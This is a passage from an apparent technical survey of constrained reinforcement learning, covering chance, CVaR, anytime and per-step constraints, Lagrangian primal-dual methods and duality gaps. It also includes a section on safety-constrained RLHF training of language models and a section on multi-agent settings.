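If every stationary policy leads to a single recurrent class, any stationary policy that meets the expected constraint also meets the sample-path constraint, because the average along almost every run equals the expected one. The robot that moves fast with probability 2/9 satisfies the sample-path constraint, but the robot that draws its policy at random before starting does not. For systems that can settle in several places, *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991) uses a decomposition approach. Chong and colleagues note that in some such systems, the sample-path constraint is equivalent to an expected constraint in each place where the system can settle.

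Long-run averages are of little use for a task that ends after ten trips. Let $C$ be the total cost of a run, discounted or not, and $\ell$ the limit on it. The ordinary CMDP requires $\mathbb{E}[C]\le\ell$. A chance constraint instead limits how often runs go over:

$$\Pr(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon.$$

In finance this is a limit on value-at-risk. It ignores how far the bad runs exceed $\ell$. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) takes this into account, since it is the average cost of the worst share $\varepsilon$ of runs:

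$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\min_\eta\left(\eta+\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\big]\right)\le\ell.$$

Any policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\ell$.

Both are hard to learn when $\varepsilon$ is small, because the agent sees so few bad runs. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost instead, which they can estimate from every run. Cantelli's inequality puts the chance of exceeding $\ell$ at no more than $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2)$ when $\mu$ is below $\ell$. Keeping this at or below $\varepsilon$ means that

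$$\left(\frac1\varepsilon-1\right)\sigma^2\le(\ell-\mu)^2.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the mean must be at least 4.4 standard deviations below the limit. This is stricter than CVaR, but no tighter bound is possible from the mean and variance alone. Tangri and Calliess found that only their method reliably met the chance constraint in all three simulated benchmark tasks.

Their method also needs the agent to remember its costs. The variance depends on the square of the total, which is not a sum of separate costs for each step. If $y_t$ is the discounted cost so far and $\gamma_c$ the discount factor for costs, then

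$$C^2=\sum_t \gamma_c^t\left(\gamma_c^t c_t^2+2y_tc_t\right),$$

so the learner can treat the square as a sum over steps once $y_t$ and the current discount $\gamma_c^t$ are part of the state.

The delivery car example shows how much these limits reduce reward. Suppose the car makes ten trips with a limit of one risky crossing, and $\varepsilon$ is 5%. In every row except the last, the car follows the same rule on every trip.

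| Limit over ten trips | Risky crossings per trip | Chance of more than one | Average total reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At most one on average | 10% | 26% | 22.00 |
| Chance constraint | 3.7% | 5% | 20.74 |
| CVaR | 0.50% | 0.1% | 20.10 |
| Mean and variance | 0.48% | 0.1% | 20.10 |
| Never more than one, no memory | 0 | 0 | 20.00 |
| Never more than one, with a count | 10% | 0 | 21.998 |

A car without memory loses more of the reward from taking risks under each stricter limit. The car in the last row crosses at once at its first busy junction and waits at every later one. It never exceeds the limit and loses almost no reward. The same policy also satisfies the chance and CVaR limits, so most of the loss in the rows for those limits comes from the car's lack of memory.

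### Limits at every step and after every history

The car with a count satisfies what McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call an anytime constraint. The cost so far must never exceed the budget $B$ at any point in any run of $H$ steps:

$$\Pr\left(\sum_{t=1}^{k}c_t\le B\ \text{ for all } k\le H\right)=1.$$

The limit works like a fuel tank, since a car cannot drive on fuel it only expects to have. Refuelling counts as a negative cost, so a trip could exceed the limit partway and still meet it at the end. The limit must therefore hold throughout the trip.

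McMahan and Zhu show that there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic, provided it can see the cost so far. But computing this policy is NP-hard, even with one state and two actions. Suppose the agent can take or leave one item at each step, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. The best policy then solves the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable load a bag can carry. With two or more budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard.

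The difficulty comes from how many different totals the agent may have to remember. The delivery car has to track only whether it has used its one risky crossing. If costs come in a few round amounts, the enlarged problem stays small and standard methods can solve it. For other problems whose costs are not too large, McMahan and Zhu give an efficient method that matches the best reward but may exceed the budget by a small chosen amount.

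An anytime constraint still lets the agent spend its whole budget in one act. A step-by-step constraint rules this out by limiting every action separately:

$$c(s_t,a_t)\le\tau\quad\text{for every } t.$$

When the designer knows the costs, this amounts to deleting the actions whose cost exceeds $\tau$. But the agent may reach a state where no permitted action remains, as when a car is already skidding. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, address this by learning how close the current policy will come to failure under the worst disturbances. They then cap the value of each action at this safety score, so that a high reward cannot make up for a dangerous future. In simulated control tasks, the trained agents had almost no safety violations.

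Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, derives a limit for each step from what is left of a total budget. If the agent has spent $C_t$ of its budget $B$ before step $t$, and the run lasts $T$ steps, the limit is essentially

$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t}.$$

A further factor lowers the threshold $\tau_t$ in dense or fast-changing traffic. When the policy selects an action whose cost exceeds $\tau_t$, a controller replaces it with a safer one. If a safer action always exists and the cost estimates are correct, every run stays within the budget.

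In four simulated driving tasks, this controller cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The cars often drove closer to others than before, which suggests that the improvement did not come from leaving bigger gaps everywhere. The controller was compared with a policy trained without any safety limit, so we can't tell from these results how much it would add to a policy that already had one.

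Sharing out a budget evenly works better when it can be used gradually than when each use is all-or-nothing. If one risky crossing is allowed in ten trips, the limit for the first trip is 0.1, but a risky crossing uses 1. The limit reaches 1 only on the last trip, so the delivery car would wait at every busy junction until then. It would earn 21 on average, compared with 21.998 for the car that keeps a count.

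None of these limits deals with Haviv's complaint that the budget is judged from the start. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply a limit to the expected future cost after every history $h$ that the agent may encounter:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}c(s_k,a_k)\,\Big|\,h\right]\le\theta(s_t).$$

The limit $\theta$ depends on the current state, so a designer can allow more cost in situations that the agent cannot avoid.

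For the discounted robot, let this limit be 1 in both states, which corresponds to the old budget of 0.1 per step. After any damage, the robot must then move slowly forever, as if it had started out damaged. Under a stationary policy, it can therefore never move fast, and it earns 1 per step. A robot that remembers whether it has broken down can move fast until its first breakdown and slowly afterward, which earns about 1.28. The ordinary budget, which is measured only from the start, allows 1.34.

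Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard in such problems. If the policy can depend on history, their algorithm finds a near-optimal one in polynomial time, with at most a small violation of each limit. The agent needs to store only a target for its future reward and another for its future cost, which it updates after each step, rather than its whole history.

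Part of Haviv's objection still applies here. In one example, two starting states lead to the same later state, where the agent can earn a reward at a cost of 1. One starting state has a cost limit of 0 and the other a limit of 1. An agent that started in the state with the limit of 0 must refuse the reward, although it would accept it if it had started in the later state.

### Language models trained to a safe average

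Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately. A reward model $R$ learns from one set of judgements and a cost model $C$ from the other. For prompts $x$ and answers $y$, the problem is

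$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le 0,$$

where the KL term discourages the model from moving far from the one it started as. This is a CMDP whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next word or part of a word. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states the same problem with a general threshold in place of 0.

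The expected cost is an average over all prompts, and a very safe answer has a negative cost. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, point out that safe answers can therefore offset unsafe ones, which they call "safety compensation". If one answer costs $-10$ and another costs 5, the average is $-2.5$ and the model meets the bound, although the second answer is unsafe.

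A trained model can meet a limit on average cost and still give unsafe answers. Safe RLHF lowered Alpaca-7B's average cost to $-12.5$, far below the limit, but the cost model still classified 9% of its answers as unsafe. For the smaller Llama3.2-3B, the average was $-6.9$ and 23% of answers were unsafe. These figures probably understate the share of unsafe answers, because the same cost model guided the training. On a partly different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated only 51% of Alpaca-7B's answers and 46% of Llama3.2-3B's as safe.

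Peng and colleagues count every negative cost as zero, so that safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones. The usual theory of Lagrange multipliers relies on the Slater condition, which requires that the limit can be met with room to spare. That is unlikely when every answer must meet the limit, so they use a penalty that never decreases during training. The share of unsafe answers fell to 4% for Alpaca-7B and 9% for Llama3.2-3B, and both models scored higher on helpfulness than under Safe RLHF.

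Giving every unsafe answer a cost of 1 and every safe one a cost of 0 would also stop the compensation, since the average cost would then be the share of unsafe answers. But the unsafe answers could still all be to one kind of question, as the car's risky crossings were all near the school.

Later work tightens the limit in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. It adds a probabilistic guarantee, but the limit still applies to the average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an approach that uses CVaR as a training goal, maximising the average reward of the worst fraction of answers.

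In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare a new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model's costs would be lower at every level, from its best answers to its worst. Their training constraint adds up the improvements across these levels and requires the sum to be large enough. As they acknowledge, a large sum does not prove an improvement at every level, so a model could improve on typical answers and get worse on the most harmful ones. Designers can reduce this risk by giving more weight to the high-cost end, and CVaR is a special case of such weighting. In tests, the method produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF and remained competitive on helpfulness.

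Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint to protect a model's safety while it learns a new task. They measure how much less likely the model becomes to give the approved answer to each of 5,000 safety prompts. The constraint allows this drop to exceed a set amount on at most 5% of the prompts. They tested the method by mixing harmful examples into the training data, with as many harmful examples as ordinary ones in the hardest setting.

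Ordinary training to classify the sentiment of sentences raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of harmful answers from 35% to 55%. With the constraint, the share was 34%, and accuracy on the task was almost as high as without it. School mathematics was harder to combine with safety. The constrained model gave harmful answers to 36% of the test prompts and solved 27% of the problems, while the unconstrained model gave harmful answers to 64% and solved 63%. The constraint also roughly doubles the time each training step takes. Because the constraint measures change from the starting model, a model that gives harmful answers to a third of harmful requests before training can keep doing so and still satisfy it.

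## The Lagrangian method with a single learner

Altman's linear program needs every transition probability, which a learning agent usually does not know. The most common alternative is the Lagrangian or primal-dual method, which subtracts a weighted penalty for each safety constraint from the reward and adjusts the weights until the agent's behaviour satisfies the constraints. The agent then needs only a way to improve a policy for a given reward, which ordinary reinforcement learning provides.

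### From a budget to a price

Write $R(\pi)$ for the long-run average reward of a policy and $C_k(\pi)$ for its average safety costs. The Lagrangian subtracts a charge for each cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\sum_k\lambda_k\,\big(C_k(\pi)-b_k\big),\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0.$$

As in the junction example, the multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$ is the amount subtracted from a policy's reward for each unit of cost above the budget and added for each unit below it. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ that any policy reaches with multipliers $\lambda$. A feasible policy keeps every cost within its budget, so its value of $L$ is at least its reward, and $D(\lambda)$ is therefore at least the best feasible reward. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimize this upper bound.

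The linear program leads to the same problem. Attach an unknown $h(s)$ to the balance equation of each state, $g$ to the equation that makes the frequencies add up to 1, and $\lambda_k$ to each budget. The dual program is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & g+\sum_k\lambda_k b_k\\
\text{subject to}\quad & g+h(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)-\sum_k\lambda_k c_k(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\quad\text{for every } s,a,\\
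& \lambda_k\ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

With the multipliers $\lambda_k$ fixed, these are the usual optimality conditions for an MDP without budgets whose reward is $r-\sum_k\lambda_kc_k$. The smallest possible $g$ is the best average of this reward, and $h(s)$ measures the advantage of starting in state $s$. The objective is therefore $D(\lambda)$.

For the repair robot, let $d$ be the advantage of starting normal rather than damaged. Moving slowly gives $g\ge1$, moving fast gives $g\ge3-d/2$, and repair gives $g\ge d-\lambda$. Doubling the second inequality and adding the third removes $d$ and leaves $g\ge2-\lambda/3$. With the budget of 0.1,

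$$D(\lambda)=\max\left(1,\ 2-\tfrac{\lambda}{3}\right)+0.1\lambda.$$

This falls from 2 at $\lambda=0$ to 1.3 at $\lambda=3$, then rises. Its minimum equals the best feasible reward, 1.3, so replacing the constraint with a penalty leaves no duality gap.

The best multiplier is also the extra reward per unit of budget when the budget grows slightly. Raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.11 would let the robot earn 1.33 instead of 1.30, or 3 units of reward per unit of budget. If some policy stays under the budget by a margin $\zeta$, as the Slater condition requires, the best multiplier is at most the reward that policy gives up relative to the best policy within the budget, divided by $\zeta$. "Always slow" gives up 0.3 and has a margin of 0.1, so the robot's multiplier is at most 3.

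### Why the gap is zero

We can plot every policy as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. For a given multiplier, we consider the lowest straight line of slope $\lambda$ that has no point above it. Its height at the budget is $D(\lambda)$. If the points fill a convex region, one of these lines touches the region's upper edge at the budget. If the edge has a dent there, every line passes above it, and the duality gap is the vertical distance at the budget between the edge and the line that is lowest there.

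For one agent the region is convex, because reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure and the set of occupancy measures is convex. The argument does not work directly on action probabilities, because standard duality theory requires a concave reward and convex costs, and return is generally not concave in the policy. The robot's cost is not convex either, since its damage frequency $p/(2+p)$ is a concave function of the probability of moving fast. When several agents act independently, the set of reachable frequencies may not be convex, so this guarantee may not hold.

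Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved under suitable conditions that the duality gap is zero for total costs with countably many states. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, extended the result to continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles. Their theorem covers discounted problems with bounded rewards and costs, and it requires the Slater condition. The proof takes the best policies for two different budgets and forms a weighted average of their occupancy measures. The resulting policy meets the same weighted average of the budgets and earns the same weighted average of the rewards. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, which, together with the Slater condition, makes the gap zero.

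A neural network cannot represent every policy. Suppose that for any policy it can produce one whose action probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon$ in total in each state. Paternain and colleagues show that the dual value then falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$\big(B_0+\lVert\lambda_\epsilon\rVert_1 B\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ bounds the reward, $B$ bounds the constraint signals, and $\lambda_\epsilon$ holds the multipliers for slightly tighter budgets. With $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction is $100\epsilon$, so small errors in the policy can matter a great deal. The condition itself is also demanding. As they point out, the networks in common use output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when the agent found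 the exact best policy for each price, and it grew when the agent had to treat larger blocks of the map as a single state.

*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) proves a zero duality gap for long-run averages in finite systems where the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The frequencies that stationary policies reach in these systems may not form a convex set. But they include every point of a convex solid except some on its boundary, and they include all of its corners, which is enough for the proof.

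They leave open the case of systems that can settle into more than one set of states. Kallenberg's three-state example shows that such systems can have a duality gap if the policy must be stationary. When the system may spend at most half its time in state 2, the best stationary policy earns 7/16, but the lowest upper bound from any Lagrange multiplier is 1/2.

A gap also appears if the designer knows the transition probabilities only within a range and wants the budget to hold in the worst case. The worst probabilities for the reward may not be the worst ones for the cost, so no single occupancy measure describes both. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap is positive whenever the range contains more than one value and zero when it contains only one.

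### The loop, and a tie at the right price

A learner does not know the best price in advance. It starts from any multiplier, often 0, and repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy on the priced reward $r-\lambda c$.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost $\hat C$.
3. Raise the multiplier if the cost is over budget and lower it if the cost is under, but never below 0:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat C-b)\big).$$

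The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. The third step is gradient descent on $D(\lambda)$, because the slope of $D$ at the current $\lambda$ is the unused part of the budget, $b-\hat C$. In the first step, some methods train the policy until it is nearly optimal for the current $\lambda$, while others make only one small improvement.

The robot's reward is 1 plus 3 times its damage frequency $y$, so the Lagrangian is $1+0.1\lambda+(3-\lambda)y$. The best policy is "always fast" when the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 3 and "always slow" when it is above 3. At $\lambda=3$, every policy gives a Lagrangian value of 1.3, including the one that leaves the robot damaged a third of the time. Only a blend of 30% "always fast" and 70% "always slow" meets the 10% damage limit exactly and earns an actual reward of 1.3, but maximizing the Lagrangian at the correct multiplier does not single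 out this blend.

With $\eta=3$, a fast round raises the multiplier by 0.7 and a slow round lowers it by 0.3:

| Round | Multiplier | Best policy | Damage frequency | Next multiplier |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | Always fast | 1/3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | Always fast | 1/3 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | Always slow | 0 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 3.2 | Always slow | 0 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 2.9 | Always fast | 1/3 | 3.6 |

If the robot moves slowly whenever the multiplier is exactly 3, its behaviour repeats every ten rounds from round 5 onwards, with three fast rounds and seven slow ones. The average over a cycle is right, with damage on 10% of steps and a reward of 1.3, but no single round has the right policy. A smaller step size does not fix this. With $\eta=0.3$ the multiplier stays closer to 3, but the policy still jumps between the two extremes, and the robot moves fast for the first 43 rounds instead of the first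 five.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) explain why such ties should be common. With the multipliers fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If the constrained problem needs a randomised policy, that policy must tie with a deterministic one at the optimal multipliers. In their example, where an agent must spend a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in another, the optimal multipliers make every policy equally good.

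They suggest that the agent keep updating the multiplier after training. It learns in advance which policy is best for each value of the multiplier, then switches policies as the multiplier changes. Under the Slater condition and with accurate measurements of the constrained quantities, the long-run averages meet every constraint with probability 1, and the reward is within a multiple of $\eta$ of the best. As long as the multiplier never reaches 0, it equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the net excess over the limit so far. The robot's multiplier never goes above 3.6, so its net excess is never more than 1.2, however long it runs.

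An agent that is still learning its policies reacts more slowly than one that has learned them in advance. In a run of the three-region example, the multiplier crossed the value at which the optimal policy changes after about 382,000 updates, but the agent's policy changed only at about 390,000. The violation in between was larger than for the agent that had learned in advance.

### Getting one policy out of the loop

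Many guarantees for primal-dual methods cover only the average of the policies from all rounds. What this means depends on what the designer averages, as the robot shows:

- The designer can pick one round at random and deploy its policy. As with the robot that drew its policy before starting, the budget then holds only on average over many robots.
- The designer can average the probabilities of moving fast. This gives 0.3, and the robot is damaged on 13% of steps, which is over budget.
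- The designer can average the occupancy measures and convert the result into a policy. This gives a probability of 2/9 and damage on exactly 10% of steps.

The third option is the safe one, but the learner must estimate frequencies for every state and action, which is impractical in large problems. With neural networks, averaging the parameters does not average the policies. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the first option also requires storing every policy from training, and that any one of them may violate the constraints badly.

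A last-iterate guarantee covers the policy the learner has when it stops. The usual way to get one is regularisation, which adds a small reward for randomness, $\tau$ times the entropy of the learner's action probabilities. This breaks the tie by giving each value of the Lagrange multiplier exactly one best policy. For the robot with $\tau=0.1$, the best policy at a multiplier of about 3.23 is to move fast with probability 2/9, which is the policy the designer wants. The robot's probability of moving fast now changes smoothly with the multiplier, and the loop can converge if the steps are small enough.

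Many methods also pull the multiplier slightly towards 0, because this makes the loop converge faster. The update becomes

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\mu)\lambda+\eta(\hat C-b)\big),$$

which comes to rest when $\hat C-b=\mu\lambda$. The settled policy is therefore a little over budget. With $\mu=0.01$ the robot ends up damaged on 13% of steps. A smaller $\mu$ reduces the excess but slows the learning.

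Lu and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for finite discounted problems under the Slater condition, without the earlier assumption that the agent may start in any state. If the learner can evaluate each policy exactly and updates the policy once per change in the Lagrange multiplier, it needs about $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ updates to bring both the reward shortfall and the constraint violation down to order $\epsilon$, so halving the error takes about eleven times as many updates. If the learner instead nearly optimises the policy before each multiplier change, it can change the multiplier in larger steps, and the total falls to about $1/\epsilon^2$.

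An agent that has to explore an unknown environment needs more data. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of episodes needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ in finite problems from about $1/\epsilon^{14}$ to $1/\epsilon^6$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes instead of more than 16,000. The method also handles large state spaces if a known set of features describes the rewards, costs and transitions, but the final policy then has an extra error that depends on how well the policy's own features fit. Any method needs at least about $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes, so there is still much room for improvement.

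### Violations that cancel

Learning theory measures the cost of training by two totals over $T$ episodes. Regret adds up how far each policy's reward falls short of the best feasible reward, and violation adds up how far each policy's cost exceeds the budget. In the weak form of violation, a cautious episode offsets a reckless one. The strong form counts only the excesses:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(C(\pi_t)-b\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\ C(\pi_t)-b\big).$$

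For the oscillating robot with $\eta=3$, the first total never exceeds 1.2, while the second grows by 0.7 every ten rounds and reaches about 70 after a thousand. If all the rounds are part of one robot's long working life and the designer cares only about total repair time, the first total is the right one. If each round affects a different person, the first total is misleading, because extra caution with seven people does not help the three for whom the limit was exceeded. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches can do irreversible harm.

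Their algorithm adds a safety margin to the regularised loop, aiming below the budget by an amount that shrinks as $t^{-1/6}$. This is slow enough to cover both the learner's errors and the excess that regularisation causes. Strong violation then stays nearly constant, and the final policy can meet the constraints exactly. However, regret is high because the margin halves only when the number of episodes grows 64-fold. In simulations with 20 states, the algorithm kept violations near zero while two other primal-dual methods oscillated. But Zuo and colleagues had multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$ to speed up learning, so they did not test the margin that the proof requires.

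To avoid violations from the first episode onward, the agent must already know a safe policy. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent starts with a policy strictly within every budget and knows that policy's costs. The method plans with pessimistic cost estimates, which keeps every policy it runs within the budgets with high probability. It then averages the occupancy measures to get a final policy. If the agent has to find a safe policy itself, total violation is at most a constant.

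Rewards and costs may also change from one episode to the next. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) explains that the usual duality argument then fails because each episode has its own best feasible policy, while regret compares the learner with one policy for the whole period. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, avoid that argument and do not need the Slater condition, but they require that the agent see the full reward and cost functions after each episode and that a single policy meet the budget in every episode. If regret is measured against a policy that meets the budget only on average over the episodes, no algorithm can keep both regret and total constraint violation growing more slowly than $T$.

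For an agent that runs without resets, changing the multiplier causes a different problem, because each change alters the values the agent has been learning. The primal-dual method in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* has regret and weak violation of order $T^{2/3}$ after $T$ steps. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, improve both to order $\sqrt T$ for finite problems by dropping the multiplier. They add the running total of violation to the state, so the penalty depends on the state and the reward function never changes. Their method requires the designer to know the Slater margin, and it assumes there is an optimal stationary policy whose averages do not depend on the starting state.

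The bounds below leave out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem.

| Work | Setting | Reward shortfall | Violation | Can violations cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Finite, episodes | $T^{5/6}$ in total | Constant | No |
| Li and colleagues | Finite, episodes, safe policy given | $1/\sqrt T$ in the final policy | None | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Linear features, changing rewards and costs | $\sqrt T$ in total | $\sqrt T$ | No |
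| Yu and colleagues | Finite, one unbroken run | $\sqrt T$ in total | $\sqrt T$ | Yes |

With a hundred times as many episodes, a total of order $\sqrt T$ grows tenfold and one of order $T^{5/6}$ grows about 46-fold. The average per episode therefore falls in both cases, but much more slowly in the second. All four results assume that the transition probabilities stay the same during learning, even those that allow the rewards and costs to change.

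## How other learners change the frequencies an agent can reach

Single-agent methods rely on fixed transition probabilities, but in a Markov game another agent can change them as it learns. That other learner may be a person. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car whose driver can override the autopilot. The driver behaves differently after getting used to the system, and an autopilot that doesn't account for this may become dangerous.

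### Joint and per-agent frequencies

With $n$ agents, the joint occupancy measure is the frequency of each state together with each combination of actions:

$$x(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_{1,t}=a_1,\dots,a_{n,t}=a_n).$$

Agent $i$'s per-agent occupancy measure adds these frequencies up over everything the others might do. If $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all agents except $i$, it is

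$$x_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}x(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

For long-run averages, both definitions replace the discounted sum with the limit of the running average. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, point out that each agent can independently estimate its own measure but not the joint one.

Some safety costs depend on the joint measure. Suppose two cars meet at a junction on every trip, and each crosses without waiting on half its trips. If they choose independently, both cross without waiting on a quarter of trips. If a traffic light makes them take turns, this never happens. If a faulty light always shows green to both cars at the same time and both obey it, it happens on half of all trips. Each car's own frequencies are the same in all three cases.

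### The induced CMDP

If the other agents keep to stationary policies and draw their actions separately given the state, agent $i$ can treat them as part of its environment. The probability that they take the actions $a_{-i}$ in state $s$ is

$$\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)=\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s).$$

Averaging over these actions gives agent $i$ a reward, a cost and transition probabilities that depend only on the state and its own action:

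$$
\begin{aligned}
\bar r_i(s,a_i)&=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),\\
\bar c_i(s,a_i)&=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,c_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),\\
\bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)&=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).
\end{aligned}
$$

These define the induced CMDP, the single-agent problem that agent $i$ faces while the others' policies stay fixed. Its discounted linear program is

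$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{s,a_i}\bar r_i(s,a_i)\,x_i(s,a_i)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{a_i}x_i(s',a_i)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a_i}\bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)\,x_i(s,a_i)\quad\text{for every } s',\\
& \sum_{s,a_i}\bar c_i(s,a_i)\,x_i(s,a_i)\le b_i,\qquad x_i(s,a_i)\ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

This has the same form as Altman's program, and the single-agent guarantees apply to it. But agent $i$ chooses only the frequencies $x_i$, while the other agents' policies help determine every coefficient with a bar. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) notes that even the set of frequencies that satisfy the flow equations depends on those policies.

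A learning agent does not follow a stationary policy, because its choices depend on what it has already seen. In *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022), agents change their policies only between episodes. Each agent therefore faces an ordinary MDP within an episode, but a new one in the next. How much the MDP changes depends on the total distance the other agents' policies move between episodes.

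### A forklift beside the repair robot

Suppose a forklift starts working near the repair robot. At each step, the forklift either keeps clear of the robot's route or crosses it. A fast move damages the robot with probability 0.5, as before, if the forklift keeps clear, and with probability 1 if it crosses.

While the forklift kept clear, the robot's policy of moving fast with probability 2/9 was the best one within its budget of 0.1. The forklift then learns a shorter route and crosses at every step. In nine visits to the normal state, the robot still makes seven slow moves and two fast ones on average, but both fast moves now lead to a repair. The robot is therefore damaged on 2 of every 11 steps, or about 18%, and its average reward falls from 1.3 to 13/11, or about 1.18. It now exceeds its budget even though its policy hasn't changed, as happened to the delivery car at the busier junction.

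The flow equation in the robot's linear program changes from $x_R=\tfrac12x_F$ to $x_R=x_F$, and the reward changes from $1+3x_R$ to $1+x_R$. The best frequencies within the budget are now 0.8 for slow movement, 0.1 for fast movement and 0.1 for repair, so the robot should move fast with probability 1/9, which earns it 1.1. The old frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 no longer satisfy the flow equation, so no robot policy can produce them while the forklift keeps crossing.

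The right multiplier also falls from 3 to 1 because each repair step now allows only one fast move instead of two. If the designer had set a fixed fine equal to the old multiplier, the best policy would now be "always slow", which leaves the whole budget unused.

### Transitions, costs and shared budgets

The forklift affects the robot by changing the robot's transition probabilities. Radanovic and colleagues measure an agent's influence, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how much the transition probabilities can change per unit of change in the agent's policy. The forklift's influence is 0.5, because crossing can raise the chance of damage from 0.5 to 1.

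An agent can affect another agent's costs even if it has no influence on the other's transitions. *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes*, by Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, studies games where each player controls its own Markov chain and sees only its own state and actions, with power control in wireless networks as an application. Each player's costs depend on all the players, so its cost coefficients are averages over the other players' states and actions. Its flow equations contain only its own transition probabilities, so the other players cannot change which state-action frequencies it can reach, but they can change which of those frequencies keep it within its cost limits.

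For example, suppose the forklift doesn't affect the chance of damage but doubles the danger from a broken-down robot, so each damaged step has a cost of 2 instead of 1. The robot is still damaged 10% of the time, but its average cost is now 0.2. To return to its budget, it must halve its repair time.

Learning also seems easier when agents affect each other's costs but not each other's transitions. Erez and colleagues prove that when each agent is told the exact values of its actions after every episode, regret over $T$ episodes grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ in general, but only as $\log T$ in that case. These results do not cover safety violations.

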